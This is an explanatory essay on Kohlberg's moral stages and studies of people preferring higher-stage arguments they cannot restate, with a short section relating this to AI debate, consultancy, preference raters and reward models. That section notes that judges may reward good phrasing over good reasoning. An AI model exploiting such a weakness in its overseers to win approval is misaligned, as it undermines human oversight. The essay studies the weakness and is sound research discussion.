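# Preferring higher-stage moral arguments without understanding them, and what this implies for AI judges

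## Moral stages, and the difference between preferring an argument and understanding it

Starting in 1969, psychologists who study how people's reasoning about right and wrong changes as they grow up reported that adolescents tend to rate more advanced moral arguments as better than the kind they use themselves, often even when they could not restate those arguments correctly. This raises the question of whether someone judging a more capable reasoner's arguments is recognizing better reasoning or responding to text that merely sounds like it. The same problem now arises when people and AI models judge debates between stronger AI systems or rate those systems' answers.

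### Six ways to defend a theft

The arguments in these studies come from a scheme that the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began building in the 1950s from interviews with just over seventy boys in Chicago. Crain (1985) describes the method in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*. Kohlberg told each boy a series of stories about moral conflicts, asked what the person in the story should do, and kept asking why.

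In the best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He pays $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Should he have stolen it?

Kohlberg cared little whether a boy said yes or no. He sorted the answers into six moral stages, which are ordered forms of moral reasoning, and what defines a stage is the structure of the reasons and not the choice they support. The easiest way to see this is to hold the choice fixed. Here is one argument from each stage, and all six defend the theft:

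1. Heinz can take the drug. He asked first, it isn't anything big, and nobody will punish him.
2. Heinz should take it, because his wife may return the favour some day.
3. Heinz loves his wife and means well. No good husband would sit and watch her die.
4. A husband has a duty to protect his wife, and the moral law that everyone lives under makes life sacred. Heinz must do his duty and then accept the penalty.
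5. People agree to have laws so that the laws will protect their basic rights, and the right to live comes before the right to property. Heinz may break the law here, though a judge should still punish him lightly.
6. Suppose that the druggist, Heinz and his wife had to settle the matter without knowing which of the three each would turn out to be. All of them would put life ahead of property, even the druggist, so saving her is the just outcome.

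Five of these follow answers or explanations that Crain gives. The fourth had to be constructed, because Crain's typical stage 4 speaker condemns the theft on the grounds that society would fall apart if everyone with a good motive broke the law. But Kohlberg (1968), in *The Child as a Moral Philosopher*, defined how each stage values a human life. At stage 4, life is sacred because of its place in a fixed moral or religious order of rights and duties, and this view can easily support a defence of Heinz.

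Kohlberg called stages 1 and 2 preconventional, because the speaker does not yet reason as a member of a society. He called stages 3 and 4 conventional, and stages 5 and 6, in which people judge laws and customs by principles or ideals, postconventional. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) adds that those ideals must be open to scrutiny. By that definition, most modern moral philosophers, on the left and the right, are postconventional thinkers, but someone who appeals to a divine command that nobody may question is not.

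People at very different stages can use the same words. A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both object that stealing is against the law, but only the adult can explain what laws are for. People at stages 4 and 5 both talk about a right to life, but at stage 4 the right is based on the authority of the speaker's group or religion, and would presumably lapse if the group valued property more. Crain notes that Kohlberg therefore insisted that scorers should not place anyone at stage 5 on vocabulary alone. Vocabulary still tends to correlate with stage. Kohlberg observed that people at stage 6 use phrases like "morally right" in a general and impersonal way. A listener who favoured that style of speech would often favour the higher stage, even without understanding its structure.

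A person's own stage is the one they mostly use when an interviewer asks for moral reasons and offers no help. In 1968 Kohlberg wrote that about half of most people's thinking was at a single stage, and a later scoring system raised that to about two-thirds across nine dilemmas. A boy whose own stage is 3 has therefore probably given a few answers at stages 2 and 4, so it isn't surprising if he can follow a stage 4 argument. Stage 5, however, does not appear until people's mid-twenties under the later scoring, and it never becomes common. Kohlberg dropped stage 6 from the scoring manual because he and others could not find people who reasoned that way consistently. A teenager who prefers a stage 5 argument has therefore chosen a kind of reasoning that few adults ever produce themselves.

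### Whether higher is better

Kohlberg thought the later stages were also better. He argued that each stage keeps what was sound in the one before and corrects a fault in it. Someone reasoning at Stage 4 accepts that Heinz has good motives, but asks what would happen if everyone acted on theirs. At Stage 5, people still accept that a society needs order, but they point out that a tyranny can be very orderly.

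Many people dispute Kohlberg's stages. Crain reports the complaint that Kohlberg based his model on Western philosophy and then applied it to everyone, which would explain why researchers rarely find adults beyond stage 3 in isolated villages. Carol Gilligan, a colleague of Kohlberg's, objected that he had derived the stages from interviews with males only, and that they undervalue an ethics of care and relationships. The psychologist James Rest replied that she had exaggerated the sex differences in scores. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, philosophers disliked a research programme that seemed to confirm Kant's ethics and refute utilitarianism, and considered it partisan. Other critics thought the highest stages were political ideology in disguise.

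If the critics are right that higher-stage arguments are no better than lower-stage ones, preferring them is not evidence of good judgment. But we can still ask, without settling that dispute, whether people respond to an argument's structure or to its wording.

### Production, comprehension and preference

Researchers can ask a person to do three things with a moral argument. Production means giving one's own moral reasons, as in Kohlberg's interview. Comprehension means understanding someone else's argument, which researchers usually test by checking whether the person can restate it without losing its point. Preference means rating or ranking arguments, or choosing the better one.

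Producing, understanding and preferring a moral argument make different demands, so a person may manage one but not another. To produce an argument, a person has to build a line of reasoning from scratch. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) compares this to recalling a telephone number from ten years ago, which is hard, whereas picking the number out of a list of five is fairly easy. Preferring an argument demands the least, because a person can tick a box without understanding anything, and the response looks the same as one from someone who understood.

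The standard test of comprehension is partly a test of production, because a person has to find words to restate an argument. Rest and his colleagues made a closely related criticism of Kohlberg's interviews, arguing that the interviews gave people credit only for what they could explain. They cited research showing that experts often cannot say how they solved a problem in their own field. A person who fails to paraphrase an argument may therefore have missed the point, or may have understood it but been unable to put it into words.

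Rest and colleagues also cite experiments on judgment without awareness. In one, people could tell which of two problems had a solution without knowing the solution. In another, an experimenter flashed irregular polygons on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice them. When people later saw the same shapes next to new ones, they liked the old ones better but could not say why. People in the first experiment were detecting a real difference between the problems, while those in the second were responding to familiarity, which has nothing to do with a polygon's merit. Being unable to explain a choice therefore tells us very little about whether the choice was good.

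### Four explanations of the preference

The recognition account holds that people prefer higher-stage arguments because they detect better reasoning that they cannot yet explain. Kohlberg gave a strong version of this account in his 1971 talk *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*. He said that a child recognizes the next stage as something already familiar, a better expression of what was latent in the child's own thought. He rejected the alternative explanation, that children respond to "fine words and external prestige", because a child doing so would not pick the stage just above their own.

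The strength of that argument depends on which stage children prefer, and the summaries differ on this. Kohlberg says that they prefer the next stage up, or the highest stage they can comprehend, though they cannot express it themselves. In Crain's summary of Rest's experiments, adolescents preferred the highest stage they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. This more surprising result removes Kohlberg's premise that preference stays within comprehension, and people following prestige would also choose the highest stage they heard.

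The surface account holds that people prefer higher-stage arguments for their wording, abstraction or prestige, regardless of their merit. Some researchers in the field have long suspected this. *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) recounts a 1984 criticism that the early experiments had not ruled out complex language as the explanation for their results.

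Two other explanations are possible. People may understand more than their paraphrases show, in which case they only seem to prefer arguments they don't understand because the test of understanding is poor. Or they may rate the higher-stage arguments more highly because they agree with the political content.

People can also prefer a higher-stage argument with hardly any insight into it. Boom and colleagues suggest, following Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist on whose work Kohlberg built, that people move to a new stage by coming to see the limits of their old way of thinking. If so, they should be good at faulting the stages they have left behind, but there is no reason to expect them to judge the stages ahead of them consistently. Someone who can see what is wrong with stages 1 to 3 will then rank a stage 5 argument above all of them by elimination. This ability to recognize worse reasoning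 doesn't help the person choose between two arguments that are both beyond them.

### What each explanation predicts

Three tests can help tell the explanations apart. One is to include lofty-sounding nonsense among the arguments. Another is to ask people to rank several arguments that are all above their own stage. The third is to match the arguments' wording so that they differ as little as possible except in stage.

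| Explanation | Lofty nonsense | Arguments above one's own stage | Arguments matched in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Low ratings | Correct order, at least for a stage or so above | Preference for the higher stage remains |
| Surface | High ratings | Order follows how lofty each one sounds, whatever the reader's own stage | Preference shrinks or vanishes |
| Comprehension beyond paraphrase | Low ratings | Correct order as far as the reader's real understanding reaches | Preference remains |
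| Political agreement | Ratings follow any political slant in the nonsense | Order follows the reader's politics | Preference remains unless the politics match too |

The nonsense test is the most direct check on the surface account, but passing it shows only that a reader can tell sense from nonsense. Telling a good argument from a slightly better one is much harder. The test also doesn't show whether a reader would reject a persuasive bad argument, because such an argument isn't empty.

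The main question in the ordering test is whether success depends on the reader's own stage. Suppose the arguments sound steadily loftier from stage 1 to stage 6. Readers who go by sound alone will then put all six in the correct order, and a twelve-year-old will do as well as a graduate student. If readers order the arguments correctly only up to about their own stage, sound is a poor explanation and Boom and colleagues' idea looks much better. If they also order arguments far above their own stage correctly, the result is ambiguous. They could be remarkably good at recognizing higher-stage reasoning, or they could be going by sound without recognizing it at all.

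Matching statements across stages is difficult. Boom and colleagues trimmed their statements to roughly equal length and, within each set, had every statement argue for the same action. This removes length and conclusion as cues, but some abstract wording has to stay. A stage 5 argument needs the idea of a right that comes before the law, and a writer who cuts the abstract words soon cuts the argument too. Statements with the same conclusion can also differ politically. One might defend Heinz on grounds of family duty and another on grounds of individual rights, and a reader may well have political feelings about which of those counts.

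The table has nearly the same entries for recognition as for comprehension that people cannot put into their own words. Only a better measure of comprehension, one that does not require people to paraphrase, could distinguish the two.

### Judges of AI systems

Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a less capable judge decides between them. It relies on the hope that the judge will recognize a flaw in an argument once the opponent points it out, even if the judge could never have found it alone.

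Consultancy is the comparison condition for debate. One AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge must decide whether to believe it without hearing from an opponent.

A preference rater is a person or model that compares AI answers, and developers use the rater's choices to train or rank models. In the terms above, this is a pure preference task, because the rater only has to choose an answer, not show that they could restate it.

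Developers train a reward model on raters' choices to predict which answer the raters would prefer. They can then use its scores instead of new human judgments to train other models, so the training can favor whatever influenced the raters, whether good reasoning or good phrasing.

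## Interview experiments that measured preference and comprehension in the same people

Most of the early evidence that people prefer moral arguments they cannot restate comes from three studies. James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Lawrence Kohlberg published the first in 1969, Rest published the second in 1973, and Walker, de Vries and Bichard published the third in 1984, after criticizing the earlier work. The idea behind all three comes from an experiment in which Turiel tested whether hearing an argument changes how a child reasons.

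### Which arguments change a child's reasoning

Stevens (1977), in *Moral Recognition Versus Spontaneous Production of Moral Reasoning*, describes Turiel's 1966 experiment. Turiel interviewed 44 seventh-grade boys to find each boy's stage, then divided them into four groups. One group heard reasoning from one stage below their own, another from one stage above, and a third from two stages above. The control group heard none. Turiel then interviewed all the boys again with a parallel set of questions. Reasoning from one stage above changed the boys' answers most, and reasoning from two stages above changed them least. The control group's answers did not change.

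If the groups were equal, each had only eleven boys. But the result fitted Kohlberg's theory well and led to the idea that arguments one stage above a person's own have a special influence. Nisan and Koriat (1989) cite a related 1972 finding by Turiel and Rothman that stage 5 arguments influenced stage 4 children more than stage 3 arguments did. Stevens reports that Moshe Blatt and Kohlberg tried the idea in Sunday school classes of eleven- and twelve-year-olds. For three months they led moral discussions in which the leader offered arguments one stage above the pupils' own. Half of the pupils advanced a full stage and another 10% advanced two, while in one control group only 10% advanced at all.

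These experiments measured changes in children's own reasoning, not which arguments they preferred. A boy might admire a stage 5 argument and still reason at stage 3 a week later, so the weak effect of reasoning from two stages up doesn't show whether Turiel's boys thought it was good. Researchers had to ask children which arguments they considered better and check whether they understood the ones they chose.

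### How to test whether someone has understood an argument

The researcher begins with an ordinary Kohlberg interview and scores it to find the person's own stage. A thirteen-year-old girl, for example, might score at stage 3. The researcher then shows her statements about a dilemma, each typical of one stage.

It helps if the low-stage statements do not all reach the same conclusion. Crain (1985), in *Theories of Development*, notes that the vast majority of children at stage 1 condemn Heinz's theft, and he cites Rest's 1973 study for the rarer stage 1 argument in its favour, that Heinz asked first and won't be punished. Without arguments like that one, a reader who only wanted to excuse Heinz would reject the stage 1 statements and seem to prefer higher-stage reasoning.

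Next, the girl puts each statement into her own words, and a scorer decides whether her version keeps the reasoning that makes the statement typical of its stage. Suppose that she reads this stage 5 statement, made up for the purpose:

> We agree to have laws because they protect everyone's basic rights. A law that protects a shopkeeper's price and lets a woman die doesn't do that, so Heinz may break it here.

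Here are four things she might say, with the verdict each would probably deserve.

| Her restatement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "He loves his wife, and any decent person would understand why he did it." | Fails. She has turned the argument into a stage 3 one about good motives and what nice people think. |
| "Life is sacred, and that's a higher law than the one about stealing." | Fails, though it comes closer. She has kept the idea that something outranks property, but she bases it on a fixed moral order, as people do at stage 4. |
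| "Laws protect basic rights, and this one isn't doing that, so he may break it." | Unclear. She may have understood, or she may have a good memory. |
| "We made the rule to help people. If it ends up killing somebody, it isn't the rule we wanted." | Passes. She uses hardly any of the original words but keeps the reason. |

All four restatements defend Heinz, so checking only her conclusion would not reveal the two failures. The first failure is probably the most natural one for her. She hears that a woman's life is at stake and that Heinz may break the law, and she supplies the kind of reason she would have given on her own. She may well feel that she has understood the argument perfectly.

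According to Boom and colleagues, the scoring manual that Kohlberg and Anne Colby published in 1987 contains more than 500 model pieces of reasoning. It classifies each one by its stage and, separately, by its content, which includes the choice it supports and the issue and norm it appeals to. The girl's first answer keeps the choice and the issue but not the stage. The three studies predate the 1987 manual, so they relied on earlier versions or on their own scoring rules.

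Finally, the girl rates the statements or ranks them from worst to best. She can rate two statements as equally good, but a ranking makes her choose between them even if she sees no difference. Either way, the researcher can now see, for each statement, both whether she liked it and whether she could restate it.

### The 1969 study

Rest, Turiel and Kohlberg tested children in two age groups, about ten and a half to twelve and about thirteen to fourteen and a half. Stevens reports that the children consistently rated statements from one stage below their own as worse than their own reasoning. They rated statements from one stage above as better, even though those were harder to understand and to paraphrase.

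Children who preferred statements from one stage up seemed to understand what the statements implied 43% of the time, and children who preferred statements from two stages up did so 28% of the time. Taken at face value, this means that in both cases most of the preferences came without demonstrated understanding.

It would be a mistake to rely on the exact figures, because Stevens gives the percentages without the number of children behind them. In a group of twenty, the gap between 43% and 28% would be three children. It is also not entirely clear which children the percentages cover. Stevens's wording suggests that they cover only the children who preferred the higher statements. If they cover everyone who tried to restate those statements, the result is weaker. For example, if 43 out of a hundred children understood a statement from the next stage and 60 preferred it, at least 17 must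 have preferred it without understanding it. But if only 40 preferred it, all 40 could have understood it.

The study also led Rest to develop the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that drops the restatement and keeps the ratings.

### Rest's 1973 study and the idea of a hierarchy

Rest called his 1973 paper *The Hierarchical Nature of Moral Judgment*. In a passage that Boom and colleagues quote, he explains that a new stage transforms parts of the old one and combines them with new elements into a new structure, rather than just replacing the old stage or sitting on top of it.

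Someone at stage 4 already has what is needed to follow an argument from stages 1 to 3, but someone at stage 3 lacks part of what is needed for stage 4. People should therefore restate arguments from below their own stage easily and have trouble with those from above it. Stevens describes this pattern as the typical result.

The hierarchy also gives people a reason to reject the stages below their own, since they have already found out what is wrong with those stages. It is much less obvious why it would make them like the stages above. If a girl at stage 3 lacks some of the ideas that make a stage 5 argument good, the argument's quality can't straightforwardly explain why she likes it. Yet in Crain's summary, the adolescents in Rest's experiments liked the highest stage best. To explain this result with the hierarchy, we must also assume either that people can sense quality they don't understand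 or that something else about the statements attracts them.

Nisan and Koriat make an assumption of the first kind. They suppose that people have some internal criterion for comparing justifications, and they find it appealing to think that this criterion is Kohlberg's order of stages, citing the 1969 study in support. But a criterion can match Kohlberg's order on a set of test statements without being the same as that order. A preference for abstract language, for example, might match it just as well.

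### How far up the preference goes

Later writers disagree about which stage the children in the 1969 study preferred. Stevens says they preferred the stage just above their own, although the 28% figure implies that some preferred statements from two stages up. Nisan and Koriat say more broadly that the children rated higher-stage arguments as better and more convincing than lower-stage ones. Kohlberg says they preferred the highest stage they understood, and Crain says they preferred the highest stage they heard.

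Most of these descriptions could be true of the same data. Suppose a child gives 2 points out of 7 to a statement from the stage below their own, 5 to one from the next stage up, and 6 to one from the stage after that. This child rates the next stage up higher than the stage below, as Stevens says, prefers higher stages in general, as Nisan and Koriat say, and likes the highest stage shown best, as Crain says. Turiel's earlier experiment may have added to the confusion, because the next stage up had the most influence there, and that could easily be described as a preference.

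The three possible rules also often pick the same statement. The table shows which stage four imaginary people would choose under each rule.

| Own stage | Stages the person can restate | Stages shown | Choice if people prefer the next stage up | Choice if they prefer the highest they understand | Choice if they prefer the highest shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
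| 3 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Only the first person's choice distinguishes all three rules. For someone at stage 4, the next stage is also the highest available, so a preference for stage 5 fits two of them.

Of the three, the rule that people prefer the highest stage they understand fits the 1969 figures least well. If Stevens describes the figures correctly, children who preferred the next stage usually couldn't show that they understood it. The rule could then hold only if the restatement test missed a lot of real understanding, which is quite possible.

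The choice between the other two rules remains open. The accounts agree that people prefer reasoning from above their own stage to reasoning from below it, but disagree on whether the preference peaks one stage up or keeps rising. If it peaks one stage up, Kohlberg's argument against prestige holds, and choosing by elimination also looks unlikely, since someone who only knows what is wrong with the lower stages has no reason to favour stage 4 over stage 5. If the preference keeps rising, both explanations remain possible.

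### Two criticisms and a new study

Walker, de Vries and Bichard reviewed several of these experiments in 1984. According to Boom and colleagues, the review found that people preferred reasoning from above their own stage and rejected reasoning from below it, but could accurately paraphrase statements from at most one stage up. This is a stricter limit than the 1969 figures suggest, since 28% is well above zero. Some of those children may have been at a higher stage than their interviews showed, or the scorers in 1969 may have been more generous.

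Walker and his colleagues had two complaints about the earlier studies. One was that researchers had not used the full range of stages. As the table shows, a narrow range makes it hard to tell a preference for the next stage from a preference for the highest stage shown. It also leaves little evidence about whether children reject reasoning below their own stage, because a child who sees only one lower-stage statement may dislike it for an unrelated reason.

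The other complaint was that statements typical of higher stages tend to use more complex language. This might explain both why people find them hard to paraphrase and why they rate them highly.

In their own study, Walker and his colleagues used all five stages below stage 6 and dealt with the possible effects of features unrelated to stage. The hierarchical pattern remained after they controlled for the difficulty of the language.

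This is evidence against the version of the surface account in which people are impressed by whatever is hard to read. But language can be impressive without being difficult. "Heinz should save her because all human life is sacred" is about as easy to read as "Heinz should save her because she cooks all his meals", but it sounds nobler. Controlling for difficulty would barely separate the two sentences, so people who go by noble-sounding words could still prefer the higher stages in a study like this one.

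Boom and colleagues are also puzzled that people can paraphrase an argument from one stage above their own. If that stage is a structure of thought they haven't built yet, it is unclear how they can paraphrase the argument accurately.

One possible answer is that most people already do some of their reasoning at the next stage. Another is that interviews underestimate what people understand. Stevens cites a 1963 study in which children understood sentences they could not have produced, and the same may well be true of moral arguments. If either answer is right, many people who prefer an argument from the next stage do understand it, and their preference needs no special explanation. Their responses to arguments from two or more stages up are then a better test of whether people can recognize quality without comprehension.

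### Weaknesses in the measurements

The interview used to determine a person's own stage is not very precise. Stevens notes that trained scorers agreed well with one another, but that researchers had reported little about whether a person would get the same score on another day. Kohlberg also kept revising his scoring system, so studies from different years didn't measure quite the same thing. And some people say too little for even a trained scorer to assign them a stage with confidence.

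If a scorer mistakenly places a stage 4 boy at stage 3, he will seem to understand reasoning one stage above his own when he correctly restates a stage 4 argument. Errors like this could account for some of the surprising paraphrases, but they can't explain why a child would prefer a statement and fail to restate it. That finding comes from comparing two responses to the same statement, so it would hold even if the researcher had misjudged the child's own stage.

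But it depends heavily on the restatement test, which children can fail because they are bad at explaining things or because they give a short answer when the point seems obvious. Rest knew of other tests, and Stevens lists two: asking people to reproduce a statement from memory, and asking them to pick the statement that matches the original from several options. Matching spares people from having to find their own words, but the wrong options have to be chosen carefully. If only the correct option mentions rights, a child can pick it by looking for the word "rights".

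The scoring is also somewhat circular. If scorers judge a restatement by the standards they use for interviews, a girl can show that she understands stage 5 only by saying something that would count as stage 5 reasoning in an interview. People who rarely talk that way will rarely pass. Some of the close link between a person's own stage and the highest stage they understand may therefore come from scoring both by the same standards.

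This problem affects the preference results less. Children were free to give a stage 2 statement more points than a stage 4 statement, whatever the scoring manual said, and that would have counted against the theory. But the manual's order still determines which statements count as higher, and researchers who accept that order also choose or write the statements. Someone who believes that stage 5 reasoning is the best may unintentionally give stage 5 the clearest and most persuasive statement. A child who then prefers it might be right that it is the best argument offered, but for reasons unrelated to its stage.

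## Questionnaire studies in which people rate arguments without explaining them

James Rest published the Defining Issues Test, or DIT, in 1974. Like participants in the interview experiments, people who take it rate and rank moral statements, but they never have to restate them. That made the test quick enough to give to whole classrooms. About half a million people had taken it by the time *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) introduced a revised version.

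Without the restatement task, researchers could no longer directly check whether people understood the arguments. To find out why some people prefer postconventional statements on the DIT, researchers have had to rely on less direct evidence, such as how people rate nonsense statements and how their answers change when they respond as somebody else.

### Stories, ratings and rankings

The original test has six stories, including the one about Heinz, and the revised test has five. In one of the new stories, famine has struck a village in northern India, and Mustaq Singh's family is close to starving. A rich man is hoarding food until the price rises. Mustaq thinks about stealing so little of it that the man probably wouldn't notice.

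The respondent first marks on a seven-point scale whether Mustaq should take the food. This answer does not affect the main scores. The respondent then rates, on a five-point scale, the importance of each of twelve short questions that someone might consider in deciding. Finally, the respondent picks the four most important questions and ranks them.

Most of the twelve items are fairly easy to match to a stage. One is whether it is only natural for a loving father to steal for his family, which is stage 3 reasoning. Another, "Shouldn't the community's laws be upheld?", is typical of stage 4. A postconventional item is whether laws are getting in the way of a claim so basic that every member of a society has it. A further item is whether Mustaq knows a good recipe for tree bark soup, and presumably few people rank it first.

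### The P score and the N2 score

The P score measures how much of a person's ranking goes to items at stages 5 and 6. Such an item earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth. The six original stories offer 60 points in all, and the score is a percentage of that total:

P = 100 × (points earned by stage 5 and 6 items) ÷ 60

Here are the rankings of an imaginary respondent.

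| Story | Places that went to stage 5 or 6 items | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz and the drug | First and third | 6 |
| Escaped prisoner | Second | 3 |
| School newspaper | None | 0 |
| Doctor and dying patient | First and fourth | 5 |
| Hiring a minority worker | Third | 2 |
| Student protest | First and second | 7 |

The total is 23 points, so P = 100 × 23 ÷ 60, or about 38. In the study that introduced DIT2, the average P score on the original test was 23 for ninth graders, 29 for new college students, 34 for college seniors and 54 for graduate and professional students.

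Nobody can score 100, because some stories have fewer than four items at stages 5 and 6. *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) gives the highest possible score as 95. That puts only 3 of the 60 points out of reach, so at least 21 of the 72 items must be postconventional. Someone who ranked items at random would therefore average about 29, or slightly more. The new college students averaged about the same, and the ninth graders averaged less.

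This result counts against the surface account. If lofty wording attracted fourteen-year-olds, they should have ranked the postconventional items above chance, but they ranked them below it. The result also looks quite different from those of the interview experiments, in which adolescents tended to like the highest-stage arguments best. However, the ninth graders' average covers only about twenty pupils, and the researchers had already discarded questionnaires they considered unreliable, including any from pupils strongly drawn to high-sounding nonsense.

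The P score ignores the ratings, and it ignores how people treat the lower-stage items. Rest's group tried dozens of replacements, and almost all of them did worse. The one they finally adopted, N2, has a second part:

N2 = P + 3 × (average rating of stage 5 and 6 items − average rating of stage 2 and 3 items) ÷ (standard deviation of the ratings of all those items)

A higher rating here means greater importance. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely a person's ratings spread, keeps people from scoring higher just by using the ends of the scale. The researchers multiply by three to give the two parts about equal weight, then rescale the result so that N2 has the same average and spread as P.

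The idea for the N2 score came partly from an ethics course for dental students. After the course, the students gave postconventional items higher priority and rejected stage 2 and 3 items more firmly. N2 reflects both changes, and it separates people with different amounts of education better than the P score does.

People with high P scores are usually also good at rejecting weak reasons; the two correlate at about .8. We would expect this if people chose partly by elimination, but also if they understood all twelve items.

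### Why the items are fragments

DIT items are much shorter than the arguments in Kohlberg's interviews. One question about Mustaq reads, in full, "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?" It doesn't specify any values or indicate whether he should steal.

Rest and colleagues made the items incomplete on purpose. They describe moral understanding in terms of schemas, general knowledge structures in long-term memory that people use to interpret new information. Someone with a postconventional schema reads the question about values and fills in the rest, perhaps by thinking that a village needs rules everyone could accept and that starving people could hardly accept one that protects hoarding, while someone without that schema sees a vague question and moves on. Rest and colleagues compare the DIT to a projective test, in which people reveal something about themselves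 by interpreting ambiguous material.

Short items are useful for testing the surface account because they leave little room for eloquence, but they also leave little room for an argument. If readers supply the reasoning themselves, those who rate a postconventional item highly already understand the idea at some level, even if they can't explain it. This is closer to comprehension beyond paraphrase than to the recognition account, in which readers meet new reasoning and recognize it as better than their own.

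The theory also implies that people give low ratings to items that make no sense to them. This is hard to reconcile with Rest's 1973 experiment, in which people often preferred arguments they showed no sign of understanding. They may have understood more than they could express. Or full-length statements, unlike fragments, may contain enough impressive wording to persuade a puzzled reader.

### The case for tacit knowledge

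Kohlberg trusted interviews because people explain their reasons in them. Rest and colleagues reply that people may know no more about how their minds work than about how their digestion works. People can report their conclusions much better than the mental steps that led to them.

When people try to explain those steps, they may repeat ideas picked up elsewhere. Rest and colleagues point out that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like John Rawls, the philosopher whose theory of justice Kohlberg used to define stage 6. Gilligan's interviewees sounded like feminists. Youniss and Yates interviewed people who said they didn't deliberate about their moral actions at all. It would be surprising if all three groups had described their thinking accurately.

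If explanations are this unreliable, a task that doesn't require them may reveal knowledge that interviews miss, especially since recognizing something is easier than producing it. This would explain why researchers who use the DIT find widespread postconventional reasoning while Kohlberg's interviews turn up very little, a difference reported by Narvaez and Bock (2002).

But the surface account explains the difference equally well, because the DIT gives people lofty sentences to choose from and an interview doesn't. Kunka (1985), in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment*, cites a correlation of .68 between scores from the two methods. We would expect a weaker correlation if DIT choices were arbitrary, but the surface account could explain this too, since people who talk abstractly may also like abstract sentences.

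### How far the comparison with grammar goes

One of Rest and colleagues' examples of tacit knowledge is a three-year-old who speaks and understands her language but can't explain its grammatical rules. She still knows the language. By the same reasoning, a person who can't explain why one moral consideration is better than another may still know that it is.

The example is good evidence that people can know things they can't explain, but weaker evidence that their preferences can be trusted, because speakers' judgments largely settle what is grammatical. If almost all native English speakers find a sentence acceptable, it is acceptable English, and a linguist whose rule forbids it has to change the rule.

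Raters' judgments do not settle which argument is sound. Consider this one:

> All the rich men in the village hoard food. Some people who hoard food are cruel. So some of the rich men in the village are cruel.

Many readers will accept the conclusion, but it doesn't follow, because the cruel hoarders may all live somewhere else. The number of readers who accept it doesn't affect whether it follows.

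The three-year-old can produce grammatical sentences even though she can't describe the rules behind them, whereas people in the interview experiments often could not produce the higher-stage arguments they preferred. Her moral counterpart is someone who argues at stage 5 but can't define it. Kohlberg's scorers would have readily given that person credit, because the interviews didn't require anyone to define a stage.

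A teenager who argues at stage 3 but chooses a stage 5 item is like a child who likes a kind of sentence that she never says. The child may well understand the sentence, but to find out, we would need a test that doesn't depend on her liking it, such as asking her to act it out with toys.

Children also get a lot of feedback on their language. If a child gets a sentence badly wrong, she may not get what she asked for. Experts who solve problems without knowing how they do it get feedback too, since they or someone else can check whether the solution works. But a person who overrates a moral argument may never find out.

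Rest's group therefore needed evidence from outside the ratings that a higher score reflects better understanding. One of their arguments is that education explains 30% to 50% of the variation in DIT scores in samples ranging from junior high school to doctoral level. We would expect this if the DIT measures an understanding that develops with learning. However, education also gets people used to abstract prose, and Kunka adds that it tends to make them more liberal.

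### Preference and comprehension across people

A separate comprehension test gives more useful evidence. In the test Rest and colleagues describe, people read a paragraph that makes a moral argument and choose which of four sentences best expresses its gist, so they don't have to paraphrase it. The test has eleven paragraphs, and each correct choice earns one point.

Among 140 people, from junior high school pupils to graduate students, comprehension correlated with the P score at .67. Among 96 people aged 25 to 28, it correlated at only .34. Correlations usually shrink when the people in a sample resemble one another, so the two figures are compatible. But some of the correlation in the first sample probably comes from age and schooling. Graduate students understand more than twelve-year-olds and also rank postconventional items higher, but the understanding may not cause the preference.

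In a related 1998 study by Darcia Narvaez, one of Rest's co-authors, eighth graders and college students reconstructed moral stories from memory. People with higher DIT scores tended to be better at recalling and reconstructing postconventional arguments. This result is harder to attribute to a liking for lofty language, because a reader who liked only how an argument sounded would have trouble reconstructing it.

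These results count against any version of the surface account in which liking a postconventional item has nothing to do with understanding it. But they don't show that people understood the items they ranked highly. Suppose three people understand arguments up to stages 2, 3 and 4, and prefer arguments at stages 4, 5 and 6, respectively. Comprehension and preference correlate perfectly in this group, yet nobody understands the argument they prefer. To rule this out, researchers would have to test whether each person understands the items they ranked.

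### Items that mean nothing

Rest himself took the surface account seriously. In 1973, Kunka reports, he suggested that people might be responding to the complex and abstract wording of postconventional statements and not to their meaning. The DIT includes a check for this. Scattered through the original test are five meaningless items, which sound lofty but say nothing. The published version of the famine story doesn't label its items, but this is almost certainly a meaningless one:

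> Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?

Researchers score the meaningless items the same way as postconventional ones, with 4 points for first place, 3 for second and so on. They discard the whole questionnaire if these items total 8 points or more under the original rules, or more than 10 under the DIT2 rules. Both cutoffs are fairly lenient. A respondent can rank a meaningless item first in one story and second in another, for a total of 7 points, and stay in the sample.

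The DIT has three other reliability checks, none of which concerns loftiness. The most important one compares ratings with rankings to detect random answers. For example, someone who ranks the question about laws first should not have rated the soup recipe as more important. The other two identify people who leave out too many answers and people who give nearly every item the same rating.

Rest and colleagues applied both sets of checks to the 200 people in the DIT2 study. The original checks removed 46 people, or 23%, including 58% of the ninth graders. The new checks removed 8 people, or 4%, including 11% of the ninth graders. Most of the questionnaires that researchers have discarded over the years failed the comparison of ratings with rankings, so the 58% figure does not show that more than half of the ninth graders endorsed nonsense items.

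The totals do show, however, that at most 8 people in 200 gave the meaningless items more than 10 points, and that figure assumes those items caused every removal under the new rules. Very few people repeatedly choose nonsense, which is evidence against the idea that raters simply pick whatever sounds grandest.

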